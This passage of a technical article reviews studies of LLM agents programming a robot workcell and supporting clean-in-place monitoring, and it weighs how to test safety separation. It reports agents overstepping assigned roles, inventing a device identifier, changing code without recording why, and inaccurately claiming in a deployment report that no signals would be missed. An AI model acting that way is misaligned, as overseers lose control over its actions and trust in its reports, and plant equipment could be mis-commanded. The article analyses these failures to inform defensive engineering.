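Liu and colleagues then had the agents add the camera. The new program stopped each block for inspection, took five images and stored the result in a queue. When a block arrived at the robot, the program matched it with the oldest result in the queue and sorted it by colour or shape. In a later revision, the robot picked up only cubes and let everything else pass. Logs, video frames and the generated code show that all of this worked. Liu and colleagues do not report the number of trials or a success rate, so the study shows that agents can build such a program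 but not how reliably they do it.

Commissioning, when engineers put new equipment into service, exposed faults that a successful demonstration would have hidden. One was that the agents changed the program's structure without recording why, or which requirement, if any, led to the change. The version that sorted by colour or shape started the robot and kept reading both sensors while the robot moved. The version for cubes waited until the robot had finished, so it can miss a block that passes a sensor in the meantime.

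The same thing could happen in the bottling plant if an engineer asked for a new label rule and the agent's revised program no longer read the jam sensor while the labelling machine was working. A test of the labels would still pass, so each revision has to go through all the earlier tests again, including those for functions nobody asked to change.

The agents also overstepped their roles. The control agent's instructions assigned all robot operations to the robot agent, but the control agent wrote the motion program itself, using software the robot agent had installed. It delegated the work only after an explicit reminder. All three agents ran in the same copy of the agent software, each with its own workspace, and apparently nothing technical kept one from doing another's job. Separate account permissions would have stopped the control agent. Liu and colleagues likewise call for enforcing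 such limits at the point where an agent gains access to a device.

The robot agent started work on the camera version without the robot's official identifier, so it made one up and used it until a later handover corrected it. This is a minor problem with a single robot, but in a plant with several similar pumps, an invented identifier could lead to a command for the wrong pump.

The agents took longer than necessary to find some faults. When messages from the sensor module failed their checksum, the control agent first diagnosed a wrong communication setting or device address. It discovered that its own program was reading only five bytes of a six-byte reply after a request to inspect the raw data. Before then, an agent with broad write access might have changed the settings of a module that was working correctly.

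The agents' most instructive mistake was to claim in a deployment report that the program would miss no sensor signals while it waited for the image recognition, because it had already ordered the conveyor to stop. The program did send that order first, but a conveyor takes time to stop, and whether a signal gets lost depends on how far the blocks move in that time.

Suppose the conveyor moves at 0.2 m/s and keeps running for half a second after the stop command. The blocks travel up to 10 cm, so a 5 cm block can pass the robot's sensor completely while the program isn't reading it. That block's inspection result stays in the queue, and the program matches it with the next block to arrive. From then on, the robot sorts each block by the properties of the one before it.

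In the bottling plant, a shift like this could put the household label on a bottle of concentrate. Nobody can rule it out by reading the code alone. An engineer has to measure how far the conveyor runs on, or add a sensor that identifies each bottle at the labelling machine.

When the workstation runs fixed code, an agent's mistake takes effect later, which gives people time to find it. Fixed code does not limit how serious the mistake can be, because the agents can install any program on the computer that moves the robot. Liu and colleagues mention no separate safety controller for the workstation. A factory that copied the method would need such a controller for the guard interlocks and emergency stops, running on a computer that the agents can't log in to.

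### Six months in a beverage plant

*Hybrid AI and LLM-Enabled Agent-Based Real-Time Decision Support Architecture* (González-Potes, Martínez-Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that helped staff at a beverage plant monitor clean-in-place during six months of regular production. Clean-in-place means cleaning tanks and pipes by pumping water and chemicals through them instead of taking them apart. The existing PLCs continued to run the cleaning with unchanged programs. Rule-based software read the sensor data and labelled the process normal, warning or critical. The language model, a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, ran on a local computer and answered operators' questions about the data. It couldn't issue commands or change settings.

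The system monitored 24 complete cleaning runs, and González-Potes and colleagues chose three contrasting ones for detailed analysis. The plant cleans one to three times a day and should have completed at least 180 runs in six months, so even the 24 are a small sample. In the alkaline wash, the labels matched the process specification about 98% of the time on average, although one of the three runs spent almost the whole stage outside the specification. In spot checks against the logs, figures in the model's answers had a median error below 3%, but nobody has yet audited the model's thousands of other answers.

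The operators got useful hints from the system. In one run, for example, slightly low flow suggested a worn pump, although the cleaning was successful. González-Potes and colleagues have not yet systematically compared such warnings with the plant's repair records.

A second rule-based program, the deterministic supervisor, compares the process with fixed limits and can send an emergency stop to the PLCs. Each evaluation is meant to take less than 0.1 seconds. But the processed data it monitors arrive only every one to five seconds, and in the one run with lasting critical conditions, the median delay before an alert was about 35 seconds. Most of this delay was intentional. Cleaning is slow, so the software waits to see whether a deviation persists. The same delay would be too long for the tank. A buyer should therefore ask for the time from the physical event to the physical response, since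 the program's evaluation time may be a tiny part of it.

González-Potes and colleagues call the supervisor a safety barrier. It is more like the tank's supervisor than the tank's trip, because it gets its data through the same message system as the rest of the software and sends its stop command to the ordinary PLCs. The six months of operation also didn't test whether the supervisor would block a dangerous command from the language model, because the model had no way to send one. That is a strength of the installation, since a plant that gives its model only read access doesn't depend on such a barrier to block the model's commands.

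The design lets operators use a chat window both to ask about the data and to request that a batch start or stop. A classifier decides which component receives each message. If it mistook "stop the rinse" for a question, the operator might get an explanation while the rinse kept running. Operators therefore need a stop button that bypasses the chat.

### What each kind of evidence can show

To judge the separation in the bottling plant, the company would want to know whether the trip still closes the valve on time when the agent does the worst its permissions allow. None of these five studies tested what happens when an agent sends a wrong command to equipment protected by an independent safety controller.

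| Evidence | Possible use for the tank | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Send the request interface thousands of forbidden, repeated and expired requests | Whether the rules reject what they should | Connections and faults that the simulation leaves out |
| Bench trial | Load a bad program into the PLC, flood the network with messages and time the trip valve | Whether real equipment responds correctly and fast enough | Years of wear, forgotten bypasses and hurried staff |
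| Deployment | Count demands on the trip, supervisor takeovers, refused requests and bypasses | How people and equipment behave in ordinary use | Events too rare to occur during the study |
| Incident | Trace how a wrong action got past each barrier | That a particular path to harm exists | How many similar plants avoided the same harm |

A simulation is the cheapest way to test the interface's rules. The company can run thousands of bad requests through it overnight whenever someone edits a rule. But the simulated plant has only the connections its programmers knew about, so the test can't reveal a contractor's forgotten cable between the office network and the safety controller.

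A short deployment without a demand on the overflow protection is weak evidence that such demands are rare. If the agent runs for six months and the level never reaches 3.80 m, the true demand rate is below about 3 / 0.5 = 6 a year, with 95% confidence. That limit is 60 times the 0.1 a year that the overflow calculation assumes. To confirm the assumed rate, one tank would have to run for about 30 years without a demand, or ten identical tanks for three years. Six months is long enough to learn about frequent events, such as false alarms, refused requests and operators approving everything.

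A single incident can disprove a claim that something is impossible, as when the Triton malware reached safety controllers through an engineering workstation. But incidents don't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many plants had the same weakness without an incident. Companies may also keep minor incidents to themselves, so a lack of published cases would be weak evidence that AI agents are safe.

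The bench trial is the most direct test of the separation, and it doesn't need an AI component. An engineer can use a short script to send every command the agent's account permits, in the worst order and at the highest rate, while a colleague raises the level in a test tank and times the valve. If the trip passes, the company needs to repeat the test only when the permissions, the network or the safety equipment change.
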